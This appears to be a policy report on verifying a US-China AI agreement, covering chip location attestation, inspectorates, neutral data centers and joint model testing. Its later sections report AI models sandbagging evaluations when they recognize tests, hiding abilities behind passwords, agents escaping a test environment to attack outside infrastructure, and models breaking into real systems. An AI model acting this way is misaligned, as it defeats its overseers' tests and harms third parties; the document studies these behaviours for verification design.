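Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a report that Voltgrid News cites. But the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, points to working prototypes on the older H100.

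| Chips | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Attestation in a commercial location tool | Trustworthy records of workloads |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Prototype location checks and pilots of outside devices | Finished, tested products |
| Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends | Designers who could change the firmware | Keys and firmware that outsiders have checked |

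Two of the pilots are small but serious. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a trial in which the engineering firm is fitting network taps to a rack of H200s and repeating parts of the rack's work to check it. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures a skeptical government would want to see. Amodo, which sells this kind of engineering and has an interest in the field's growth, says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support such tools.

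### What Washington is asking for

American politicians want chip tracking mainly to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have security mechanisms before they leave the country. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

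In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who sponsored the House version, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately said "of course we can do this" when he went over the technical questions with them, but gave him nothing on paper. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes his account. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

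Foster is the only source for those conversations, but other evidence makes them believable. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since developed some. The bill also demands less than the industry's objection implies, because as drafted it would accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of pings. The objection is stronger against a system that a hostile state cannot fool, which is a harder goal than the bill sets.

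At the end of November, senators were still considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill. On November 30, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said the defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Nvidia acted first, announcing the same day that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the American export control office. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described its original form as an optional software update for customers who wanted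 to monitor their chips' performance.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were all Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 1% of what chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Megaspeed alone, the Singapore company with the unaccounted-for chips, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to a provider that refuses. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

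So far, the American measures would give China no evidence about whether the United States was complying with a treaty. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, and Nvidia's requirement covers foreign cloud companies, but 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and those are the chips China would most want to check. The measures could still be useful for testing the technology at scale.

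### A rival's keys

The central difficulty for a treaty is that a check run by one country's company may reassure that country but alarm its rival. China reacted this way in the summer of 2025, when its authorities summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported days later that American officials were discussing changes to the software or the chips themselves that would make tracking easier.

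China accused Nvidia of making chips that could be shut down remotely as well as tracked, according to a reader's comment quoting the accusation under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied having built in any backdoors, and China published no proof of one. Another reader asked how a GPU with no network connection of its own would receive a shutdown command, but then suggested that a hidden trigger in the data might deliver it.

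Beijing had reason to be suspicious even without proof of a backdoor. The same month, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the servers themselves. Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. He now plans a bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a location check might later become a way to disable the chips.

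A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, so the chip doesn't need an off switch. But the designer that signs the firmware could use an update to add other functions, including an off switch, so a promise about the current version gives little assurance. Chinese owners could protect themselves from a new off switch by refusing all updates, but this would leave existing security holes open and give a verifier less reason to believe what the chips signed.

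Deception is as much of a problem as sabotage. Suppose the United States and China both adopt the example rule, and American data centers supply attestations from Nvidia chips. Nvidia decides which keys count as genuine, and the American government has legal power over Nvidia. The company could certify keys that don't belong to any real chip and use them to sign records of harmless work while the actual chips trained a forbidden model. China could not detect the deception from the signatures.

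The American government would have the same problem with Huawei, which could issue false keys for its Ascend chips. A more basic problem is that American law cannot make Huawei supply any evidence. A scheme that covered only Nvidia's chips would also miss Huawei's output, which in 2026 could be enough for nearly three forbidden runs in 90 days. China would object that such a scheme exposed American chips in Chinese data centers while giving China little information about American data centers. Huawei has to take part on the same terms as Nvidia, with the same access to its firmware and the same checks on its keys.

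### Making the hardware acceptable to both sides

One remedy is to publish only the parts of the design that matter for security, since Nvidia and Huawei would not publish whole chips. Baker and colleagues propose small, dedicated components with open designs that companies could build into their products. Engineers from both sides could study the designs for flaws. They would also have to cut up and scan finished chips to confirm that the factory had followed the designs. Baker and colleagues list matching such scans to the design files among the problems still unsolved.

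If scanning chips for tampering worked, random sampling would make it affordable. If enough American chips had been doctored to hide a 90-day run, a random sample of 134 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for misdeclared servers. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost about $4 million. Sampling does much less against spying and sabotage, which might require only a handful of altered chips in the right building. The sample would almost certainly miss those.

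Joint vetting would also have to cover the keys. Inspectors from both sides could be present at the packaging plant when each chip receives its key, and record the public key beside the serial number in the production register. China would then have its own list of genuine chips in American data centers, without having to ask Nvidia for it. The chips could also require two signatures on any new firmware, one from the designer and one from the other side's experts. This requirement would slow urgent security fixes and would be hard to add to chips already sold.

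The separate devices avoid some of these problems, because a tap or meter that both sides have designed, built and inspected does not depend on the honesty of Nvidia or Huawei. The chip designers would still have to explain how their chips exchange data and, for the strongest versions of these devices, change some connections, so they could obstruct the work by withholding documents. But checking a document against a running machine is easier than looking for a secret in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

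Baker and colleagues are wary of monitoring hardware that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. For a shutdown function, it is hard to decide who should hold the keys. If the United States, China and an international inspectorate each held one and a shutdown required all three, a violator could refuse to sign the order and keep its chips running. If a shutdown required only two, a rival and the inspectorate could together switch off a country's AI industry, which hospitals or armies may depend on. Neither government is likely to accept a two-key rule. A three-key rule is safer but adds almost nothing to an agreement under which a member can already be asked to stop.

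Leaving out the shutdown function would be wiser, because verification only has to produce evidence, and governments can decide how to respond to a violation by ordinary political means. It would also make it easier for China to accept American chips with location checks, and for the United States to accept whatever Huawei builds in return.

An agreement that could not wait for monitoring built into the hardware could rely on human inspectors. They can count chips without a designer's keys and install external monitoring devices without trusting the designer's firmware. Designers are useful for those tasks but replaceable. Members would need them to get continuous evidence from millions of chips without visiting each one, because only a designer such as Nvidia or Huawei can make its chips sign statements that their firmware does not already support.

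## Inspectors and technical bodies that rivals will accept

Human inspectors would need an employer that both sides accept. If American officials enter a Chinese data center, the Chinese government will suspect them of spying. If a neutral agency sends the inspectors, both governments must believe that the agency is competent and that the other side does not control it.

Most of the relevant experience comes from nuclear weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what happens inside a state, mainly whether material for civilian use stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let states check each other, for instance on how many missiles each has deployed. The example rule needs both kinds. China would want to know whether the American government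 is keeping its promise, and both governments would want to know whether a company in Malaysia is using commercial chips for a forbidden run.

### Four kinds of inspectorate

Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range nuclear forces. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host covered them to hide their shape. Each government got the results from its own inspectors, so it didn't have to trust anyone else's report.

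The arrangement lasted only as long as the two governments could work together. Visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania, says the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three major nuclear powers. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was nevertheless pushing for a similar arrangement with China, in which the two countries would visit each other's nuclear sites. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons, so even a few visits would be new.

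A global agency sends inspectors of many nationalities, whom governments find easier to admit than a rival's officials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, inspects chemical plants in its member states, including China and the United States. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may still reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

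Brazil and Argentina had both run secret nuclear programs, and in 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and a commission with two members from each country governs the agency. The IAEA inspects the same plants, which guards against the two partners covering for each other. However, the two countries' presidents had toured each other's nuclear sites several years before ABACC existed, so the agency built on trust that was already growing.

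The last option is a private company certified by the member states. Governments already let private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, inspect ships on their behalf. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors can check limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. A company can hire quickly and pay what engineers expect. But its home government could order it to reveal what it had learned, and it might be lenient with the clients who pay it. It would be more credible running a narrow service, such as the location checks CSET has in mind, than deciding whether China had broken a treaty.

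| Inspectorate | Access | Speed | Expertise | Cost | Risk of espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals inspect each other | Wide while relations hold | Fast | Each side's own specialists | Low, with no standing agency | High, since inspectors work for the rival |
| Global agency | Broad, in many states | Slow when members disagree | Broad, but hosts can reject people | Highest | Lower per inspector, but one agency holds many secrets |
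| Joint body of two rivals | Equal on both sides | Fast, unless they deadlock | Staff on loan from both | Low | High, but equal for both |
| Certified company | Whatever the contract allows | Fast | Can match industry pay | Fees | Depends on the company's home government |

Two rivals could manage without a neutral body if they were willing to admit each other's officials. This gets harder as the number of members grows. If each of twelve governments wanted to check all the others itself, they would need 132 separate inspection relationships, compared with twelve for a shared inspectorate. Malaysia might also refuse both American and Chinese officials but accept a mixed team. Most versions of the example rule therefore require a shared inspectorate, though no existing organization is essential to that role.

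Daley describes a technical secretariat that the United States and China would control jointly. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would produce tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access if it found signs of a violation. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley assumes that both governments would rather have early warning of the other's progress than a chance at a secret advantage. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, no matter who employed the inspectors.

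### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a state

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper from the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes three streams of information behind each IAEA conclusion:

- reports from the state, some obligatory and some voluntary;
- the agency's own findings, mostly from inspections;
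- other information, such as news, scientific articles, the agency's databases, and what governments volunteer about each other.

Analysts compare the streams of information and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Suppose an AI inspectorate did the same. A host declares 500,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors find all of them. But chip makers' records show that buyers in the country received 600,000, and satellite images show a new hall with large cooling towers that is not on the host's list. The missing 100,000 could perform 10^27 operations in under ten months.

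The IAEA also limits its conclusions to what its access can support. For a state that has accepted only the basic safeguards agreement, it normally concludes only that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. It can conclude that the state has no undeclared material only if the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. An AI inspectorate should be equally careful about concluding that a country has no hidden data centers.

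The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. For the example rule, a comparable quantity might be 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one forbidden run a year. A state with 320,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete four runs between annual conclusions. Yearly conclusions would therefore be too slow without more frequent evidence from meters, network taps or the chips.

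Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and asked how long each would take to introduce and how hard that would be technically, institutionally and politically. Three examples show how much the difficulty and time vary.

Krawec rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible. IAEA software gathers articles, announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's database of data centers already does part of this.

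Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes send the IAEA trade data that no agreement requires, or report more often than they have to. AI developers could publish summaries of their compute use, incidents and outside audits. Many already publish some safety information, but they can stop at any time.

A full hardware inventory, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that facilities submit, gets a low rating. It would cover memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips, and would stay confidential. Krawec objects that no central body has the power to demand such lists. A treaty could create that power, so the low rating is less discouraging than it looks. The example rule needs the inventory but could probably work without the other two tools.

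### Staff and money

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, of which roughly €160 million pays for nuclear safeguards. The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of €80 million to €90 million. ABACC has a few dozen permanent staff and borrows its inspectors from the Brazilian and Argentine governments.

These are small sums in the AI industry. At $30,000 a chip, the 320,000 chips for a 90-day run would cost $9.6 billion. A year of nuclear safeguards worldwide costs about 2% of that.

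The number of inspectors also looks manageable. If five people spent a week at each of 200 large data centers four times a year, the visits would take 4,000 person-weeks, or 200 inspectors each spending 20 weeks a year in the field. The IAEA has more inspectors than that. Monitoring devices and the engineers to maintain them would add a lot to the cost, but recruitment may be harder than funding. An inspectorate on international civil service pay would compete with AI companies for people who understand both chips and training code.

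### Three approaches from Chinese and Western researchers

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve authors from both sides. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The three approaches would make different demands on an inspectorate.

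Oversight depends on people who examine records, premises and models and judge what they see. It needs an organization with trained staff and a right of entry, and that organization could take any of the four forms in the table. Oversight could start sooner than other methods of verification, but it reveals the most to human inspectors.

With proof, the developer supplies evidence that an outsider can check without seeing the underlying secrets. This needs fewer inspectors, but some technical body still has to set the standards, review the software and keep the list of valid keys. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University is optimistic about this approach, and writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs, the purest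 form of the idea, because these proofs take too much computing to use at scale. Both views can be right, because proving one small fact about a model takes much less computing than proving how a developer carried out an entire training run.

Checks on infrastructure (chips, networks and buildings) need engineers who can install devices, repair them and return regularly to look for tampering. A joint body suits this work best, because neither government is likely to let the other's engineers install equipment alone.

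### What "neutral" has to mean

Inspectors from a neutral country such as Switzerland may still bring unsafe equipment, so owners of data centers will want to know what the equipment does, where the data goes and what the inspectors will remember.

Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while revealing almost nothing else about it. An electronic barrier kept the detailed measurements inside and showed only whether the object had passed. The specialists built prototypes, but the governments never used them. This suggests that two rivals and an international agency can design such a device together, but that a working design doesn't guarantee governments will agree to use it.

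For AI, Harack and colleagues suggest a building in which both sides examine monitoring equipment at the same time. If the sides tested a device separately, even by taking turns, each would fear that the other had altered it. Joint examination works for simple electronics, but nobody can inspect all the transistors in a leading AI chip without destroying it. The monitoring devices should therefore use older, simpler chips, which engineers from both sides could watch being made.

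Another option is to install two devices, one from each side, that make the same measurement independently. Harack and colleagues raise this for network equipment, where both devices would compute fingerprints of the traffic. If the fingerprints differed, both governments would know something was wrong, and a third device from an outside party could help show which was faulty. Only the host's device would keep a copy of the data.

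The fingerprints would then go to a neutral data center that both sides build, maintain and guard. A check there would run as follows:

1. While a developer's computers work, trusted equipment sends the verifier fingerprints of the code, data and model.
2. The developer later brings the actual files to the neutral data center in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier fingerprints, so the developer cannot substitute others.
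4. A program that both sides have read tests the files against the rule.
5. Only the agreed result leaves the building.

A single yes-or-no result reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out this way. Small secrets are harder to protect. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in a million, which might be enough to learn how a developer trained its model. The developer therefore needs some control over which questions the program can run, but the verifier wants to keep them secret because developers could train a model to pass questions they know. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides read the program while hiding the questions and the model from the people involved. The program would have to limit what information a hidden question can extract.

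Neither rival will fully trust analysis computers that run on the other's chips. Running each test on both Nvidia and Huawei chips would expose a false result from either. The two brands round numbers slightly differently, so the sides would have to agree how closely the results should match. Comparing results would not reveal a chip that secretly stored data. Guarding against that would require controlling everything that enters or leaves the building, including radio signals.

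People will still need to make some judgments, for example when an automated test gives an unclear result. An assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, so Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. They also say that in extreme cases assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most situations. Even the ban would make recruitment harder, since the best candidates would be giving up the best-paid jobs in their field.

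Inspectors at ordinary data centers also need rules about what they can take away. They could leave with serial numbers, chip counts, seal records and agreed test results, but not with model weights, training data or code. The host could examine notes and photographs before inspectors took them off the site, as long as it could not delete the agreed evidence. If a photograph showed something secret, both sides could keep it in a sealed file until they settled the dispute.

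Whichever country hosts the neutral data center could seize it. Harack and colleagues compare it to an embassy, which its own state guards but the host could still take by force. A site in a third country would reduce each rival's fear of the other but would not remove the risk of seizure. Deleting the files after each test would limit what anyone could seize.

### Building the equipment together

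Rivals are more likely to trust equipment that they helped to develop. Shih and colleagues expect that finding verification arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing, as well as work with government authorities and industry.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent, the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the two sides compared methods for estimating the size of a blast. Two years later, they brought into force a treaty limiting underground tests, which they had signed in 1974 but had not ratified because they lacked an acceptable way to check compliance.

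Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a suitable subject for cooperation between rivals, because it need not reveal much about how to build more capable models. A joint AI experiment could start with a single rack of older chips running a published model, so neither side would have to share secrets. Engineers from both countries would attach their own network taps and power meters, and a third team would try to run undeclared work without being caught. The results would give both governments the same evidence about the equipment's weaknesses, though they would not show that it could withstand a determined state.

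Harack and colleagues also propose cash rewards for outsiders who find flaws in published designs. The rewards could attract more scrutiny than even two great powers could organize by themselves, and they give smaller countries a way to contribute without joining the inspectorate.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare for international coordination to slow automated AI research if necessary. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. So far neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a joint laboratory or experiment.

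### The case against a strong central agency

A single inspectorate would be an attractive target for spies. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Inspections can also be a cover for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Iraqi communications. Spies would have far more to gain from an AI inspectorate that had a map of every large data center or copies of the best models.

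The best protection is to collect less. The agency could hold fingerprints and chip counts while the files stay with their owners, except during short visits to the neutral data center. Those visits would still be dangerous. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts did not believe any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. The neutral data center would need better security before either government should bring a valuable model there. Disconnecting it from outside networks would help, but would make it harder for both sides to monitor remotely.

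Critics also worry that an agency that licensed training runs might favor some companies and block others, and that whoever controlled the agency would control much of the AI industry. This is a strong argument against letting inspectors issue licenses, but a weaker one against inspection. The IAEA's staff report what they find, and its board of member governments decides whether to refer a state to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto action there, so neither should expect the Council to punish the other for breaking the example rule. The injured side would instead respond on its own, by suspending its obligations or leaving the agreement.

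Powerful members can influence an agency without formally controlling it. In 2002 the United States pushed through the dismissal of the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Fixed terms, mixed inspection teams and raw evidence shared equally with both rivals make such pressure harder. ABACC's equal representation protects each partner from the other but also allows deadlock. The veto over challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China carries the same risk. If those two agreed to overlook each other's violations, no other member could force an inspection.

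The most serious objection may be that international inspection is slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. A state with 320,000 chips could complete a dozen forbidden runs in that time. Members could shorten the delay by sending automatic alerts to all governments at once and setting a deadline for the technical finding, but they could not set a deadline for every government to agree on what the finding means. An AI agreement should therefore let members act on the inspectors' evidence before the board votes.

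### What the United Nations has offered

The UN's most direct contribution is *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page June 2025 brief from its Scientific Advisory Board. It gives the views of independent scientists and does not commit the UN. The board sees hardware checks as particularly attractive where the parties cannot find an outside auditor they all trust. It also lists neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together as an option. Among the experts it consulted about hardware checks between states, the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought the idea impossible.

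The brief also describes a simpler reporting system, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The system would work better when Anthropic rents chips from xAI than when Google trains on chips in its own data centers, because Google would be confirming its own notice.

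On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call cannot bind governments, and the Trump administration opposes global rules.

Neither the brief nor the call creates an inspectorate, gives anyone the right to enter a data center, or provides money for staff. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. It took until the 1970s for the agency to begin inspecting all the nuclear material in states that had promised not to build a bomb.

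## What AI developers must open to joint testing

Even a perfect inspection of a data center shows only how a developer used its chips. Two training runs of 10^27 operations can look identical to inspectors, even if only one produces a model that could help a terrorist make a virus. The example rule therefore also requires tests of the model itself, and only the developer can supply the weights.

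### A joint evaluation, step by step

AI safety institutes have run joint test exercises, but no developer has yet submitted a model for rival governments to test against a binding pass mark. A workable procedure would need five steps, and leaving out any of them would make it possible to cheat.

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the testers before it learns any of the questions. Otherwise it could bring a tamer model, or adjust the model to the questions.
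2. The testers agree on the tasks and pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise each government could move the bar to suit its own companies.
3. The testers run the model on secret questions in a closed facility, such as the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. If the weights could leak, no developer would come. If the questions could leak, developers would train their next models on the answers.
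4. Every party signs the same result, which states the fingerprint, the tasks and the scores. Otherwise a developer could reuse one model's pass for another, and a government could later dispute what the testers found.
5. After release, inspectors check that customers are getting the model that passed. Otherwise the pass may describe a model that nobody uses.

A fingerprint is easy to compute, but developers rarely serve exactly the file they trained. They usually compress the weights to save money, which changes the fingerprint completely. They also add instructions, filters and software tools, and a model with a web browser can do far more than the same model without one. The developer would therefore have to commit to the whole package, including its method for compressing the weights, which the testers could repeat. It would also have to resubmit the model after updates. A short retest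 after every update would be safer than judging which updates matter by the number of operations they use, because removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it.

Pass marks also need to require enough attempts to detect rare failures. If a model passes by giving no usable help with a biological weapon in 300 attempts, a model that gives such help once in 1,000 attempts on average would still pass 74% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it give such help at least once.

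The United States and China would have to agree on what to test for. Biological weapons look like the easiest place to start, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. But good test questions about making these weapons are themselves dangerous, and each government may want to hide its best ones from the other. Each could bring its own sealed set of questions and let the other side read a random sample.

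The facility must also prevent the model from escaping. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). If an American model escaped from a joint test into a Chinese network, Beijing might interpret the escape as an attack.

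The check after release is a goal of the verification pilots now under way. Amodo wants developers to be able to prove that a given set of chips is serving a specific model that passed certain tests, even when the only users are the developer's own researchers. Inspectors could record a random sample of questions and answers, rerun the questions on the committed weights, and compare the answers. As with misdeclared servers, 299 samples would probably expose a different model that produced 1% of the answers. If the developer gave an untested model to a single customer who received 0.01% of the answers, inspectors would need about 30,000 samples. The same model can answer the same question slightly differently each time, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

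### Four levels of access

Developers can open a model to testers at several levels, and a pass mark means something different at each.

| What the developer opens | What testers can conclude | What they still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | What someone who broke the safeguards could get | Abilities that the model hides, or that a little more training would bring out |
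| Internal records | How the developer says it trained the model, and what its own tests found | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Weights, inside a secure facility | What the model can do after further training, and part of how it works inside | How the developer trained it, unless the records come too |

Suppose the public version of a model refuses all 300 requests for help with a pathogen, but the version without safeguards answers 200 of them correctly. The model has the dangerous knowledge, and safety depends on how hard the safeguards are to break. That may be acceptable if the model runs only on the company's own computers, where the company can repair a broken safeguard, but it is not acceptable if the company plans to publish the model's weights.

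Testers could check internal records for evidence that the training data contained leaked test questions, which would make a high score worthless. They could also compare the operations in the training logs with those the developer declared.

Developers can give testers access to a model's weights without handing over a copy. Testers could send instructions to the facility's computers, for example to train the model further on a few dangerous tasks, and receive only the new scores. Developers will still resist this level of access the most, since it puts their most valuable property at the greatest risk. But without it, testers have few ways to deal with a model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

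### Models that recognize a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts taken from both tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell which of two examples was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may well match people by now.

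Models can behave differently when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, found that models took fewer secret, forbidden actions when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Some of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security tests whose instructions described everything as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

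When an evaluation uses a pass mark, the danger is that a model will deliberately do badly in order to pass. Suppose a model fails if it solves more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model being tested can solve 60%. If it recognized half the tasks as tests and deliberately got those wrong, it would score 30% and still fail. If it recognized 80% of them, it would score 12% and pass. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help.

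Better methods need deeper access to the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password, though a model that had learned to resist such training might be harder to unlock. Researchers can also look inside a model for the signal that accompanies suspicion of a test and suppress it. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outsider could not use either method through a public interface, so a signed result should state what access the testers had.

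### What staff can reveal

Some evidence exists only in people's memories. Engineers may know that their company trained a second model without declaring it, or that a manager asked for a tamer copy of a model to give the testers. Baker and colleagues would keep whistleblowing narrow in scope and confidential, so that staff could report a violation to the verifier without publishing company secrets.

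AI developers' staff sometimes notice risks long before outsiders do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A report can be unlikely if people are afraid to come forward or if few know about the violation. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. If, in addition, only 20 people know, it falls to 2%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which overstates the chance of a report because people who work together tend to share loyalties.

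Employees in some countries will have more to fear from reporting than those in others. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about an undeclared training run could face charges of leaking state secrets. Democracies also punish such disclosures when they involve national security. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, for 18 years after he revealed its nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986. Still, China would probably learn more about American companies from staff reports than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. The United States would then have to rely more on chip counts and intelligence.

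Interviews have the same weakness, because they work only if people feel free to talk. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists still refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. Better lie detectors might help one day, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

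### What developers have accepted so far

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump at the White House. The accord includes four voluntary steps, among them internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026).

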